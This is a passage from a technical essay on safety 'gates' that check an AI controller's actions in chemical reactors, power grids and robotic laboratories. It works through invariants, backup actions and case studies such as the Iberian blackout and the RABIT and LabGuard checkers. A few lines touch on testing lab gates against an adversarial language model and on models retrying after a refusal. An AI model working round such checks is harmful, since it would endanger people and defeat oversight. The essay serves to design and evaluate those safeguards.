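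The last layer, a rupture disk set at 400 psi, also acted too late. Investigators calculated that a disk of any size at that setting was unlikely to save the vessel once the second reaction had begun. If the existing disk had been set at 75 psi, it would probably have opened during the first reaction and let the solvent boil off, carrying away heat and ingredients. The vessel's 600 psi pressure rating was irrelevant, as in the 360 K example.

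A similar accident happened in November 2024 at a Givaudan caramel colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026), a runaway decomposition of the sugar destroyed a 2,500-gallon reactor and killed two workers. Insurance Journal's *Runaway Reaction Likely Caused Fatal Explosion at Food Color Plant in Ky* (2025) reported that tests showed a runaway could start within the reactor's normal range of temperature and pressure. A gate that only kept the reactor within that range would have given no protection, because part of the range was outside the invariant set.

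### A known column and a new reaction

The answers to the six questions differ greatly between a distillation that a plant has run for years and a reaction that nobody has run at full scale.

| Question | Known distillation column | New reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Do instruments measure the state? | Yes, if someone tests the level gauges | Temperature and pressure, but often not how much unreacted material remains |
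| Does the model predict the next state? | Yes, from balances of mass and heat and years of data | Only for the reactions that chemists have found |
| Does a known bound hold on the disturbance? | Feed and weather stay within recorded ranges | Not on the heat from an undiscovered reaction |
| Does a backup action always exist? | Usually, by stopping the feed and the heat early enough | Only if cooling or venting can outpace the fastest reaction |
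| Does the safe set capture the harm? | Yes, through limits on level and pressure | Yes, but the matching temperature limit is unknown |
| Does anything detect a departure? | A mass balance, often with time to spare | Unexpected heating, sometimes with minutes left |

The model of the column is good enough for a gate with an invariant, and the main weakness is measurement. A company could build the gate from a mass balance, an independent level sensor and a shutdown that starts while the column still has room for the incoming liquid. Product quality needs a separate limit, but a bad batch of butadiene costs the company money and does not endanger anyone.

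With a new reaction, the unknown chemistry matters most, and finding it takes tests beyond the normal range, because more data from normal operation will not reveal it. The investigators found T2's second reaction by heating small samples of the recipe until something happened, which T2 could have done before it built the plant. After such tests, the highest tested temperature can serve as the edge of the operating envelope. The gate then has to keep the reactor cool enough that the backup action can still hold it below that edge.

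The choice of process can make this much easier. In a *semi-batch* reactor, operators add one ingredient gradually, so they can stop the feed if the cooling fails. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) simulates an AI that tunes 14 parameters of such a recipe for a polymerization, a reaction that links small molecules into long chains, while ordinary PID loops control the temperature. If the AI breaks a limit, it only receives a penalty. Gating an AI's control of polymerization may soon matter in practice, because staff at ENEOS want to use their AI on the polymerization plant downstream of the column, which they expect to be "a difficult challenge".

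A gate for such a reactor could limit how much unreacted ingredient is present at any time. Suppose each kilogram of the ingredient releases 1 MJ when it reacts, the contents take 5 MJ to warm by 1 K, the reactor runs at 350 K, and tests have shown no other reaction below 380 K. If 150 kg reacted at once with no cooling, the contents would warm by 30 K to 380 K. The gate would block any feed that would take the unreacted amount above 150 kg, and the AI could otherwise choose the feed rate.

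This rule needs the heat per kilogram, which a laboratory can measure, and an estimate of how much has reacted. It doesn't need the reaction rate, which is the hardest thing to predict. The gate can estimate how much has reacted from the heat the coolant has removed, because each megajoule removed at a steady temperature accounts for one kilogram. If the coolant's flow meter reads 10% too high, the gate will overestimate the amount reacted by 10%, which is 100 kg after 1,000 kg has reacted. A cautious gate would therefore subtract the meter's possible error from its estimate and allow less unreacted material as the batch goes on.

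## Balancing and protecting a power grid

Supply on a power grid has to match demand every second, even while equipment fails, so a gate on an AI that runs part of a grid needs a backup action that keeps working, as a gate on an aircraft does. The gate would have to keep the *frequency* of the alternating current near its nominal value (50 Hz in Europe, 60 Hz in North America), the power on each line below what the line can carry, and the *voltage* at every point within a set range, as operators do now. Frequency follows from the mechanics of spinning machines, and line flows follow from the laws of circuits. Voltage depends much more on the settings of equipment that the operator neither owns nor sees. A loss of voltage control blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025.

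*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) explains how several layers of control regulate a grid's frequency. When a power plant fails, the energy stored in the other plants' spinning machines fills the gap at once. Automatic controllers on individual plants then raise their output within seconds. A central controller restores the nominal frequency over tens of seconds to minutes. After that, *dispatch*, the periodic choice of how much each plant should produce, rebuilds the reserves. An AI could take over any of these layers, but a gate has far more time to check a dispatch than to check a controller that reacts in milliseconds.

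### How fast the frequency falls

The generators in conventional plants are heavy rotors that turn in step with the grid. If one plant fails, the others keep supplying the full demand for a moment by giving up energy of rotation, which slows them down. Engineers measure this store by the inertia constant H, the number of seconds for which the stored energy could replace the full output of the system's capacity. Because the energy grows with the square of the speed, slowing the machines by 1% releases about 2% of it. A shortfall ΔP, as a share of capacity, therefore lowers the frequency at a rate of

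f0 × ΔP / (2H)

where f0 is the nominal frequency. This is the *swing equation* without its smaller terms, such as the drop in demand when motors slow down. The table applies it to a 50 Hz grid that loses 5% of its supply and has to stay above 49.2 Hz. The last column assumes that reserves start at once and rise steadily until they cover the loss.

| Inertia H (s) | Initial fall (Hz/s) | Time to 49.2 Hz with no response (s) | Latest time for reserves to reach full power (s) |
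|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.21 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

An AI dispatcher that minimises cost will want to turn off conventional plants when wind and solar power are cheap, and each plant it turns off lowers H. A gate could allow this on two conditions:

largest single loss ≤ reserve

f0 × largest single loss × T / (4H) ≤ present frequency − 49.2

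where T is the time the reserve takes to reach full power. With a 5% loss, an H of 4 seconds and a T of 5 seconds, the frequency would dip by 0.78 Hz, and the gate would pass the dispatch. If the AI proposed turning off enough plants to bring H down to 3 seconds, the dip would be 1.04 Hz, and the gate would block it. The AI could still have its way by moving the reserve to batteries that respond in one second, since the dip would then be only 0.21 Hz. The present frequency also matters. From a starting point of 49.95 Hz, even the original dispatch fails.

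These conditions make the grid's current state safe against one loss. After that loss, the reserve is in use and the frequency is low, so the conditions do not hold again until the slower layers have restored both. The guarantee therefore assumes that large losses come some minutes apart. If a second one comes too soon, the last backup is automatic equipment that disconnects some customers.

### A filter in each inverter

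Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through *inverters*, electronic converters that have no heavy rotor to slow down. They can change their output in a fraction of a second, so they can make up for some of the lost inertia if something tells them when to act. A barrier function can do this. The margin is the distance between the frequency and its limit, and the filter requires that

rate of fall ≤ a × margin

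where a is a positive number that the designer picks. Take the grid with an H of 4 seconds again, ignore its other reserves, and set a to 1 per second. After a 5% loss the frequency falls at 0.31 Hz/s, so the filter does nothing until the margin is down to 0.31 Hz, which takes about 1.6 seconds. When the margin is 0.1 Hz, the inverters have to supply 3.4% of system capacity. At the limit they have to supply all 5%, and the frequency stops falling.

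Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, first define an ideal filter that finds the smallest set of corrections across all inverters that satisfies this condition at each one. They prove that if the frequencies at the inverters start within the limits, they stay there for all time. The proof allows the loads to behave in almost any way because it assumes that each inverter can deliver whatever power the filter requires.

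This ideal filter is impractical even with unlimited power, because it needs the angle, speed and turbine power of every generator, along with every load and set-point, in one place and without delay. So Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese derive a local version that uses only the frequency at the inverter and its rate of change. If the frequency falls faster than the condition allows, the inverter adds power until the fall slows enough, then withdraws the extra power as the grid recovers. It needs no messages from other inverters because the measured frequency already reflects their actions.

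The local filter lags behind the ideal one, so the frequency can cross the limit. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese give an upper bound on how far, which grows with the filter's time constant, how fast the loads change and the errors in measuring frequency. If the measurements are perfect, the possible violation over any fixed period shrinks to zero as the filter gets faster, but measurement errors leave a remainder that a faster filter can't remove. The bound also grows exponentially with the total time the filter has spent intervening, so it covers an unlimited period only if that total is limited. This is plausible when the filter handles occasional accidents and the other controls bring the frequency back each time. An AI that kept the grid close to its limit would use the filter constantly, and the bound would no longer cover an unlimited period.

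The team tested the local filter on the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test grid based on New England's (a *bus* is a point where lines, generators or loads meet). They designed the filter with a simplified model and tested it in a much more detailed simulation. Five inverters and five generators had to keep the frequency at the inverters within 0.07 Hz of 60 Hz when demand suddenly rose by a total of 525 MW. Several inverters broke the limit without the filter, and none did with it. The result was the same with seven inverters and three generators.

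Two further tests showed how the guarantee fails. When the researchers capped the inverters' power, two inverters reached the cap and the frequency at one of them fell below the limit. When they slowed the filter down, the simplified model and the detailed simulation both stayed safe up to a time constant of about 12 milliseconds, less than one cycle of the current. Beyond that, the frequency crossed the limit in both, but sooner and by more in the detailed simulation, so the simplified model had underestimated the risk. The team leaves delays in measurement and response to future work.

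The power cap matters most for an AI dispatcher, because a solar farm that sells everything it can produce has no extra power to add when the frequency falls. The gate's state should include a farm's spare capacity along with inertia and reserves, and the gate has to stop the dispatcher from selling that capacity.

### What researchers can certify so far

The inverter's hardware also limits its current. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) presents a filter that keeps one inverter's current below its maximum for all time, provided that the grid's voltage stays bounded. This is a good invariant for the inverter because the maximum comes from the equipment and the model covers one device. But it can work against the grid in an emergency, when the grid may need more power than the filter lets the inverter supply.

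In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) model the whole grid, including voltages as well as frequency. Their filter can wrap around an existing controller, including a learned one, as long as the controller's commands vary smoothly enough with the state, a condition shared by the Guardrails theorem for jets. They also compute, in advance, an envelope around every path the grid could take, and check that the whole envelope lies within the limits.

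The two certified cases are mild. In both, demand rises by 2% in less than a second, with a forecast error of about 1%. One certificate covers voltage for 1.5 seconds on a grid with four generators, and the other covers frequency for 2.5 seconds on the 39-bus system. The second took about 8 minutes to compute, roughly 200 times as long as the period it covers. A preliminary attempt to prepare the method for a 140-bus model did not finish in practical time, and a national grid is far larger.

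Outside these cases, the filter helped but gave no guarantee. When a generator failed on the small grid, the frequency left its ±0.5 Hz band even with the filter, though by less than without it. When demand on the 39-bus system rose by 15% in one second, the filter reduced the worst voltage violation by a factor of 5.6. When demand rose by 20% over two seconds, the simulation collapsed without the filter and survived with it, though the voltage left its band. In each case the controllers had too little power to stay within the limits, which no gate can fix once the disturbance has happened.

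The disturbance bound was also hard to set. The theory needs limits on the load's time derivatives up to the fourth or fifth order. Albustami and colleagues found that plausible-looking limits also allowed the load to grow to thousands of times its normal size within 1.5 seconds, so they narrowed the bound to small deviations from a forecast. The narrower bound excludes sudden failures, which are the events people most want a guarantee against.

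### Checking a dispatch against the loss of any one element

Grid operators already have a gate for line flows. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, connect a windy region to a city. Together they can carry 3,000 MW, but if one fails, its share moves to the other two almost immediately. At 3,000 MW, each remaining line would have to carry 1,500 MW. The safe set therefore includes transfers up to 3,000 MW, but the invariant set includes none above 2,000 MW, the most that two lines can carry. The operator limits the transfer to 2,000 MW so that losing any one line doesn't overload the other two.

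Control-room software applies this rule to the whole network. Starting from the present state, it simulates the loss of one line, transformer or generator at a time and calculates the resulting flows and voltages. EPRI, the research institute of the US power industry, notes that such tools typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event triggers them. Each check takes one calculation of steady flows, so a network with 10,000 elements needs 10,000 calculations, which is feasible, while checking every pair would need about 50 million.

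An AI dispatcher could work behind the same check, except that the software would examine each proposal before any plant received an instruction. If the AI proposed sending 2,300 MW to the city, the gate would calculate that losing a line would put 1,150 MW on each of the others. It would then cut the transfer to 2,000 MW and raise output near the city to make up the difference. The AI could pursue any objective within that limit, and engineers could build the gate without a new model.

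The check covers one loss and assumes that the operator can recover before the next. After losing one of the three lines, the operator has to reduce the transfer from 2,000 to 1,000 MW, because another failure would leave a single line. This recovery is possible because overhead lines take time to overheat. If each line can carry 1,200 MW for 15 minutes, the operator could start from 2,400 MW, provided that plants near the city can add 400 MW in those 15 minutes. Raising these plants' output is the backup action, so the gate has to confirm that they have enough spare capacity.

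The safety of assuming one loss at a time depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose each of the 10,000 elements fails once in five years, 20 others would be dangerous to lose soon after it, and recovery takes 15 minutes. If failures are independent, one of those 20 is lost during recovery in about one outage in 8,800. With 2,000 outages a year, that is about once every four years, and many of those cases would be harmless because the grid was not at its limit. The estimate is useless if failures are linked, which can happen in a storm or when protective relays automatically disconnect equipment.

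The gate also needs an accurate record of which lines are in service. If one of the three is out for repair but the gate's records still list it as in service, the gate will approve 2,000 MW, and the next failure will put all of it on one line. Meter readings would reveal the error before any line is overloaded, because they would show 1,000 MW on each of two lines instead of the calculated 667 MW on each of three.

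### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and took 16 hours to restore it, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published an expert panel's final report the following March. The panel found that many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators, led to a fast rise in voltage and cascading failures.

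Voltage depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing net work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it, such as long, lightly loaded lines, raises the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), since updated with the panel's findings, traces how the absorption disappeared.

In the half hour before the collapse, the grid's frequency and power flows oscillated. Operators connected more lines and reduced exports, among other measures. More lines damp oscillations, but they also supply more reactive power. From 12:32:00 to 12:32:48, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW. These plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so the grid lost about 100 MVAr (the unit of reactive power) of absorption. Shortly after 12:32:57, protection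 disconnected generation near Granada that had been absorbing another 165 MVAr. About 19 seconds later, more plants disconnected near Badajoz and elsewhere, and the grid then fell out of step with the rest of Europe.

Suppose a region at risk of such a cascade has several plants, each of which absorbs 150 MVAr and disconnects if the voltage exceeds 440 kV. Losing 100 MVAr of absorption raises the voltage by 4 kV, so losing one plant raises it by 6 kV. At 438 kV every plant is running and every limit holds, but if any one plant fails, the voltage rises to 444 kV and all the others disconnect. The invariant set therefore ends at 434 kV. If renewable output could also drop by 500 MW in the same minute, as it did in Spain, the set would end at 430 kV. As with the runaway reactor, the set ends well inside the equipment limit.

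Albustami and Taha give two reasons why the check against single losses misses disconnections caused by overvoltage. The check calculates the steady state after an event but not the seconds before the grid settles, when relays act. It also uses voltages on the main network, whereas a plant's relay may measure the voltage behind a transformer inside the plant. When the Granada generation disconnected, the 400 kV network there was at 417.9 kV, only about 4.5% above nominal. The final report documents several disconnections that resulted from overvoltage on the plants' side.

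*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that even significantly higher inertia would not have kept the system synchronized. A gate that enforced only the two frequency conditions could have approved that day's dispatch and made no difference. The backup action for frequency may even have made the problem worse. When the frequency fell, automatic equipment disconnected customers as designed, but disconnecting customers takes load off the lines, which raises the voltage, and overvoltages were already widespread.

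A gate for voltage would need to act within seconds. Operators had been switching in *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. The panel found that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds and that only automatic devices could have limited the voltage rise. According to EPRI, the number of voltage-controlling plants scheduled for that day was the lowest of 2025, and nobody had replaced one that became unavailable the night before. An invariant-based gate would have checked the schedule that evening, when the loss of the plant removed part of the backup action and there was still time to call up another.

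Albustami and Taha propose a check that comes close to such a gate. For each possible event, including an operator's own switching, it predicts the voltage at every relay during the time the relay takes to act. From this it works out which plants would disconnect next and looks for the cheapest fast action that would prevent it. If data on a relay are missing, the method uses bounds, and it does not give a verdict of "safe" when the bounds are too wide. In tests on four standard grids and a 2,000-bus grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the relays' time window, and it never called a plant safe that then disconnected within that window. These tests compared the method with simulations, so they could not reveal errors that the method and the simulators share. But the method is much closer to practical size than the certificates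 for 39 buses.

The blackout was the first of its kind in Europe, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, so a gate built on a list of past events would not have covered it. Albustami and Taha point out that the contributing factors were all familiar. Unlike the unknown reaction at T2 Laboratories, the cascade could have been represented in advance by a model of the relays and the plants' reactive power.

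### Equipment that behaves as its software tells it

A conventional generator's inertia comes from the mass of its rotor, which stays the same for decades, while an inverter's response depends on its programming. Dall'Anese and colleagues report that operators have kept inverters out of the higher layers of control partly because their behaviour is often unknown. A change in settings could also make a previously correct model wrong without any visible sign. The gate's operating envelope should therefore list the software versions and settings that engineers have tested, and an update should count as a departure from the envelope until someone has repeated the tests.

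Large data centres raise a similar problem on the demand side. Dall'Anese and colleagues warn that they concentrate a great deal of consumption in one place, and that this consumption can change quickly and unpredictably with the computing. As with cooling, the power connection limits how high the load can go, but the load can also fall to zero. Suppose a cluster of data centres uses 1,500 MW on a 30,000 MW grid, and a brief voltage dip makes every site switch to its own batteries. With an H of 4 seconds, the frequency rises at 0.31 Hz/s, as fast as it would fall after losing a 1,500 MW plant. The lines that fed the cluster are suddenly lightly loaded, so the voltage rises as well.

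A gate can handle this if its list of single losses includes the whole cluster. Deciding which sites belong together is difficult because it depends on the settings of their protective equipment. If ten 150 MW sites all respond to the same dip, the loss is 1,500 MW, and reserves sized for the largest site would cover a tenth of it. Grid operators could ask for a site's protection settings before connecting it, or require the sites to use different ones. Dall'Anese and colleagues also see data centres as a possible resource, since some can reduce their consumption on request. A contract for that would give the gate one more backup action.

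### The six questions for three tasks

| Question | Frequency | Line flows | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do instruments measure the state? | Frequency, yes; inertia and spare capacity need estimates | Yes, if the records of lines in service are right | On the main network, but often not where the relays are |
| Does the model predict the next state? | Well over a few seconds, if inverters respond as specified | Well, for steady flows | Only with correct data on relays and plant controls |
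| Does a known bound hold on the disturbance? | The largest loss, if nothing else follows from it | One loss per recovery period | Not where plants may change output at any speed |
| Does a backup action always exist? | Reserves, then disconnecting customers | Changing plant output within minutes | Only with fast devices that still have capacity to spare |
| Does the safe set capture the harm? | Yes, for this one cause of blackouts | Yes | Yes, if the limits apply at the relays |
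| Does anything detect a departure? | The rate of change, within seconds | Meters, usually before an overload | Relays, often too late for people |

Regulation could strengthen some of the weak answers for voltage. The panel listed the lack of ramp limits among the causes of the blackout in Spain. If a rule had spread the 500 MW reduction over ten minutes instead of 48 seconds, the operators might have had time to switch in a reactor by hand. Such a rule would bound a disturbance that previously had no bound, and a gate could rely on that bound to the extent that plants comply. Requiring relays to tolerate a higher voltage would enlarge the invariant set directly.

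Gating an AI that chooses the dispatch every five minutes looks feasible with existing tools if the gate checks reserves and the loss of any single component together and keeps extra margin on voltage. If the gate rejects every proposal or the AI stops working, the faster control layers keep balancing the grid, and a conventional dispatch program can take over at the next interval. An AI that switched lines and reactors during an emergency would need a much better gate. The operators in Spain connected lines to fix one problem and made another worse, and a gate that modelled only the first problem would have approved the switching.

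## Robotic laboratories

In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. That software is now often a language model. A gate between the software and the equipment has to check how the robots move, how the software uses the instruments, what happens inside the vials, and what the experiment is for. Engineers can predict the path of a robot arm well, but nobody can predict what people will do with a new compound. A single gate for the whole laboratory would be only as good as its worst predictive model, so it makes sense to judge these four layers separately.

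### Keeping a moving arm away from people

A robot arm near people, like a train, has to be able to stop before it reaches anyone. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, its second part now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that work alongside people. One method it covers is *speed and separation monitoring*. According to InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a vendor's guide, the robot adjusts its speed to its measured distance from the person and stops if that distance falls below a minimum.

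The minimum follows from simple mechanics, since the person keeps walking while the robot reacts and stops:

separation = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + stopping travel + sensing margin

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to stop, and travels 0.15 m while stopping. In those 0.4 s the person covers 0.64 m and the arm covers 0.25 m, so they need to be at least 0.89 m apart, plus a margin for sensing error. If the sensor can be wrong by 10 cm, the distance rises to 0.99 m. If the sensor is a scanner near the floor that detects legs, the margin also has to cover the person's outstretched arm, which adds most of a metre.

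With the same braking strength, a slower arm can work much closer to people.

| Arm's speed (m/s) | Stopping time (s) | Separation before the margin (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.31 |

An AI planner could therefore run the arm at full speed in an empty room, and the gate would slow it as someone approached. The invariant set is every combination of speed and distance that satisfies the formula, and the backup action is to stop. The disturbance bound is the person's walking speed. Someone running at 3 m/s would need 1.45 m of separation.

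The model is good, but laboratories don't always have the sensors it needs. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis et al., 2024) reports that staff at the University of British Columbia's Berlinguette Lab said they had given up safety sensors because of false alarms and malfunctions. Standards may not require such sensors either. ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to non-industrial robots, although ISO (2016) notes that its principles can be useful elsewhere.

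A simpler solution is to enclose the robot. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Yellowstone Public Radio, 2026) describes how Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, encloses each of its robotic arms in glass. The gate then only has to ensure that the arm is still whenever the enclosure is open. That check should run on hardware that the planner can't access. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 adds cybersecurity requirements, which matter more if a language model that writes code shares a network with the robot.

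### Rules for the instruments

Wattoo and colleagues built their checker, RABIT, for the Hein Lab at their university. The lab has a robot arm, a device that doses powders, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hotplate, and students control them with short Python scripts. Small mistakes can be expensive. The dosing device's glass door has broken because a programmer forgot the command to open it.

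RABIT intercepts each command before it reaches a device and compares it with a record of the laboratory's state. It applies 11 general rules, such as that the arm may not enter a device whose door is closed and that no device may exceed its preset limit on temperature or stirring speed. Four more rules are specific to the Hein Lab, including one that allows liquid to be added to a container only if the container already holds a solid. After each command, RABIT reads the state again. If the state differs from what the command should have produced, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user.

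These limits apply to single actions, as did those in the data-centre trial, where they gave no lasting guarantee. They are closer to sufficient here because most of a lab's state changes only on command. A closed door stays closed and an empty vial stays empty, so the system can always fall back on doing nothing.

Stopping is not always safe. RABIT stops an experiment by halting the script, so a hotplate that is already on would keep heating unless something else turned it off. Wattoo and colleagues also point out that stopping can be dangerous if the arm is holding a vial of a volatile substance, because someone may bump into the arm. A better backup would set the vial down in a safe place before stopping.

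To test RABIT, a collaborator acting as a naive programmer made 16 potentially harmful changes to working scripts. RABIT initially caught 8 of them, and 12 after its developers modified it. Adding a simulator that checks the arm's whole path against the objects around it brought the total to 13. RABIT raised no false alarms, and the modified version caught all six faults that could have broken expensive equipment. If each mistake has a 13 in 16 chance of being caught, the chance of catching ten in a row is about one in eight. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their results as a detection rate for real use, since one person made up all the faults.

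The faults that RABIT missed at first mostly involved something missing from its record of the state:

- Two arms collided because each used its own coordinates, and converting between them left an average error of 3 cm. RABIT now either lets only one arm move at a time or puts a virtual wall between them.
- A vial in the gripper hit the platform because RABIT's model of the arm did not include what the arm was holding. The developers fixed this.
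- An experiment continued without its vial because the gripper has no pressure sensor. RABIT still can't detect this.
- One arm silently skipped a move that it couldn't compute. Its next move could then follow a path that nobody had planned, which only the simulator caught.

The record also has to be correct at the start. A researcher at the Hein Lab spent about three hours describing the equipment to RABIT, and the developers then spent about four hours finding errors in the description, including a coordinate with the wrong sign. A gate using that coordinate would apply a correct rule at the wrong location.

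### Putting a check between a language model and the hardware

RABIT's developers had careless programmers in mind, but a language model can write far more scripts than a student and will usually try again after a refusal. Recent systems differ in what a program must pass before it reaches the hardware. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) lists a verifier, a simulation of the laboratory, a rule check and an authorization token.

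One approach limits what the model can express. In *PUDA* (2026), the model can combine named commands into a protocol, but only human-reviewed driver code controls the hardware, and the model can't rewrite that code during an experiment. *LabEvolver* (2026) adds a check on the current state, which would stop an arm from picking up a pH meter while it is still holding a test tube.

A model that writes its own control code is harder to check than one limited to a list of named commands, because a script can do many things that the list does not allow. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) places a separate program between a language model and an ion-trapping apparatus, and this program must approve every call. The developers then used a deliberately adversarial model to find the limits of the protection, and they do not claim that it would resist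 a determined attacker.

The system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) simulates each protocol in advance and rejects any that would overfill a container, cause a collision, stir too fast or mix incompatible chemicals. Its developers call these limits invariants, which is accurate for a container's volume because the volume rises only when a command adds something. But the simulation follows one predicted course of events, which doesn't include a blocked pipette or a dropped vial. *AEGIS* (2026) therefore also monitors the pipette's movements during the run. Its developers report that such failures routinely go unnoticed until a later test fails or someone sees an empty well.

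*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these checks with a filter, based on the idea of a barrier function, that limits the arm's workspace, joint angles and speed. It also uses a language model to translate written safety rules into checks that a program can run. For example, hydrochloric acid comes with a warning not to mix it with sodium hypochlorite (bleach), because the mixture releases chlorine. LabGuard turns this warning into a check that blocks any pour or transfer that would combine the two.

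Yang and colleagues tested LabGuard only in simulation. It caught 54 of 70 unsafe scenarios when people had translated the rules and 41 when the model had. No version caught the other 16, because they needed checks that LabGuard doesn't have, such as tracking a reaction that gives off heat. For rules from sources not seen in training, the model reproduced the exact condition only 23% of the time, although it was much better at identifying which actions a rule applied to.

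In a simulated pouring task, the filter on the arm's movements reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.9 per run, and the full system reduced them to 0.6. The filter was the most effective single component, and it does not depend on how the language model interprets any rule.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes barrier functions for the whole laboratory, including the chemistry. In its example, an AI planner tries to add all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicts that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, so the gate rejects the command, and the planner adds the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes instead. The evidence for this approach is thinner than for RABIT. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026), which builds on Safe-SDL, still describes the gate as proposed and lists systematic hardware and safety tests as future work.

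### Limiting the amount instead of predicting the reaction

The catalyst example works only if the simulation includes the rate at which the reaction gives off heat. Chemists get that rate by measuring the reaction at different temperatures and concentrations, so a reaction that nobody has run has no validated rate model. Models fitted to similar reactions can be badly wrong because a catalyst or an impurity can change a rate by orders of magnitude. There may also be a second reaction that nobody knows about, as at T2 Laboratories. *Safe-SDL* accepts that new reactions may need conservative assumptions about heat until someone has measured them.

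The gate does not need a rate if it assumes that all the energy is released at once, as with the feed limit for a semi-batch reactor. This requires an upper bound on the energy per gram and a container that can withstand the release.

Suppose the laboratory limits each experiment to 1 g of reactive material and assumes that it can release at most 5 kJ/g, slightly more than the conventional figure for TNT (about 4.2 kJ/g). The worst case is then 5 kJ. That would warm 100 g of water by only 12 °C, so a dilute solution is harmless in this respect. If there is no solvent to absorb the heat, the energy goes into hot gas, and in a closed space filled with air the pressure rises by roughly

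0.4 × energy / volume

In a 10 L steel vessel the pressure rise is about 2 bar, which a vessel rated at 10 bar can easily hold. In a sealed 1 m³ cabinet it is only 0.02 bar, but that puts 2,000 N on each square metre of wall, about the weight of 200 kg. A light cabinet would need a vent. The vial would probably burst, so the vessel also has to stop the fragments.

The assumed 5 kJ/g is too low if the material can burn in air, because many organic liquids release 20 to 45 kJ/g when they burn. The container also limits the oxygen available to a fire. A 10 L vessel of air holds about 2.8 g of oxygen, and organic fuels release about 13 kJ per gram of oxygen consumed, so a fire in it could release up to about 37 kJ, more than seven times the original worst case. Filling the vessel with nitrogen would prevent such a fire.

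The limit must also cover all the material that one accident can set off. If a rack holds 96 vials of 1 g each and one explosion can set off the others, the worst case is 480 kJ. The laboratory would have to put shields between the vials or apply the 1 g limit to the whole rack.

The gate for this layer adds each proposed dose to the amount already in the vessel and blocks the dose if the total would exceed 1 g. A balance can check the total, and the backup action is to add nothing. The Hein Lab's script limits each dose to 10 mg. That limit would be inadequate on its own, because 1,000 permitted doses into the same vial would total 10 g.

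Many automated experiments are small enough to satisfy an energy limit easily. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make an organic dye in wells holding 0.2 mL of liquid. Based on their recipe, a well with the largest dose of potassium permanganate, the most effective ingredient, contained about 1.5 mg of reactive material. At 5 kJ/g, this material would release about 7 J and warm the liquid by about 12 °C, however fast it reacted.

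A limit based on energy does not cover poisons. Releasing 1 g of chlorine into a 50 m³ room would produce a concentration of about 7 parts per million, while workplace limits are typically 1 part per million or less. The laboratory would need a lower quantity limit for toxic gases or an enclosure with its own ventilation.

Quantity limits are weaker still in biology, because living material grows. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, but if it divided every 30 minutes with unlimited food, its descendants would weigh 1 g after 20 hours. The gate can bound growth inside a vessel by limiting the nutrients, but no such bound exists outside it, so keeping the vessel closed matters more than the starting amount.

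### What the product is for

A gate that checks only the robot's motion can't distinguish a 10 µL transfer of dye from one of nerve agent. Limiting quantities enough to make explosions harmless doesn't help much either, because 1 g of a very potent poison contains many lethal doses. To stop a dangerous product, the gate needs information about what the product is and how it affects people.

The first of these is sometimes hard even for chemists. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued and ended up with a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement. Liu and colleagues had more evidence for their dye, since three chemists reviewed the agent's identification and a sample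 of the known compound confirmed it.

Knowing what a compound does is harder. ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant based on a language model, checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals, including ingredients for weapons, before it plans a synthesis. This is useful, but the lists contain only substances already recognised as dangerous. For a new compound, the gate would need a model that predicts toxicity from structure, and no such model has a reliable bound on its error. Even a complete list could not determine how a chemical will be used, because many ordinary chemicals have both harmless and harmful uses, depending on what people do after the material leaves the laboratory.

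A gate can still control where the product is. It could keep every new compound in a locked store inside the laboratory until a person approves its release. A vial's location is easy to measure and changes only on command, so this gate could guarantee that no new compound leaves without approval, though the usefulness of that guarantee would depend on the person's judgement.

### Who approves what

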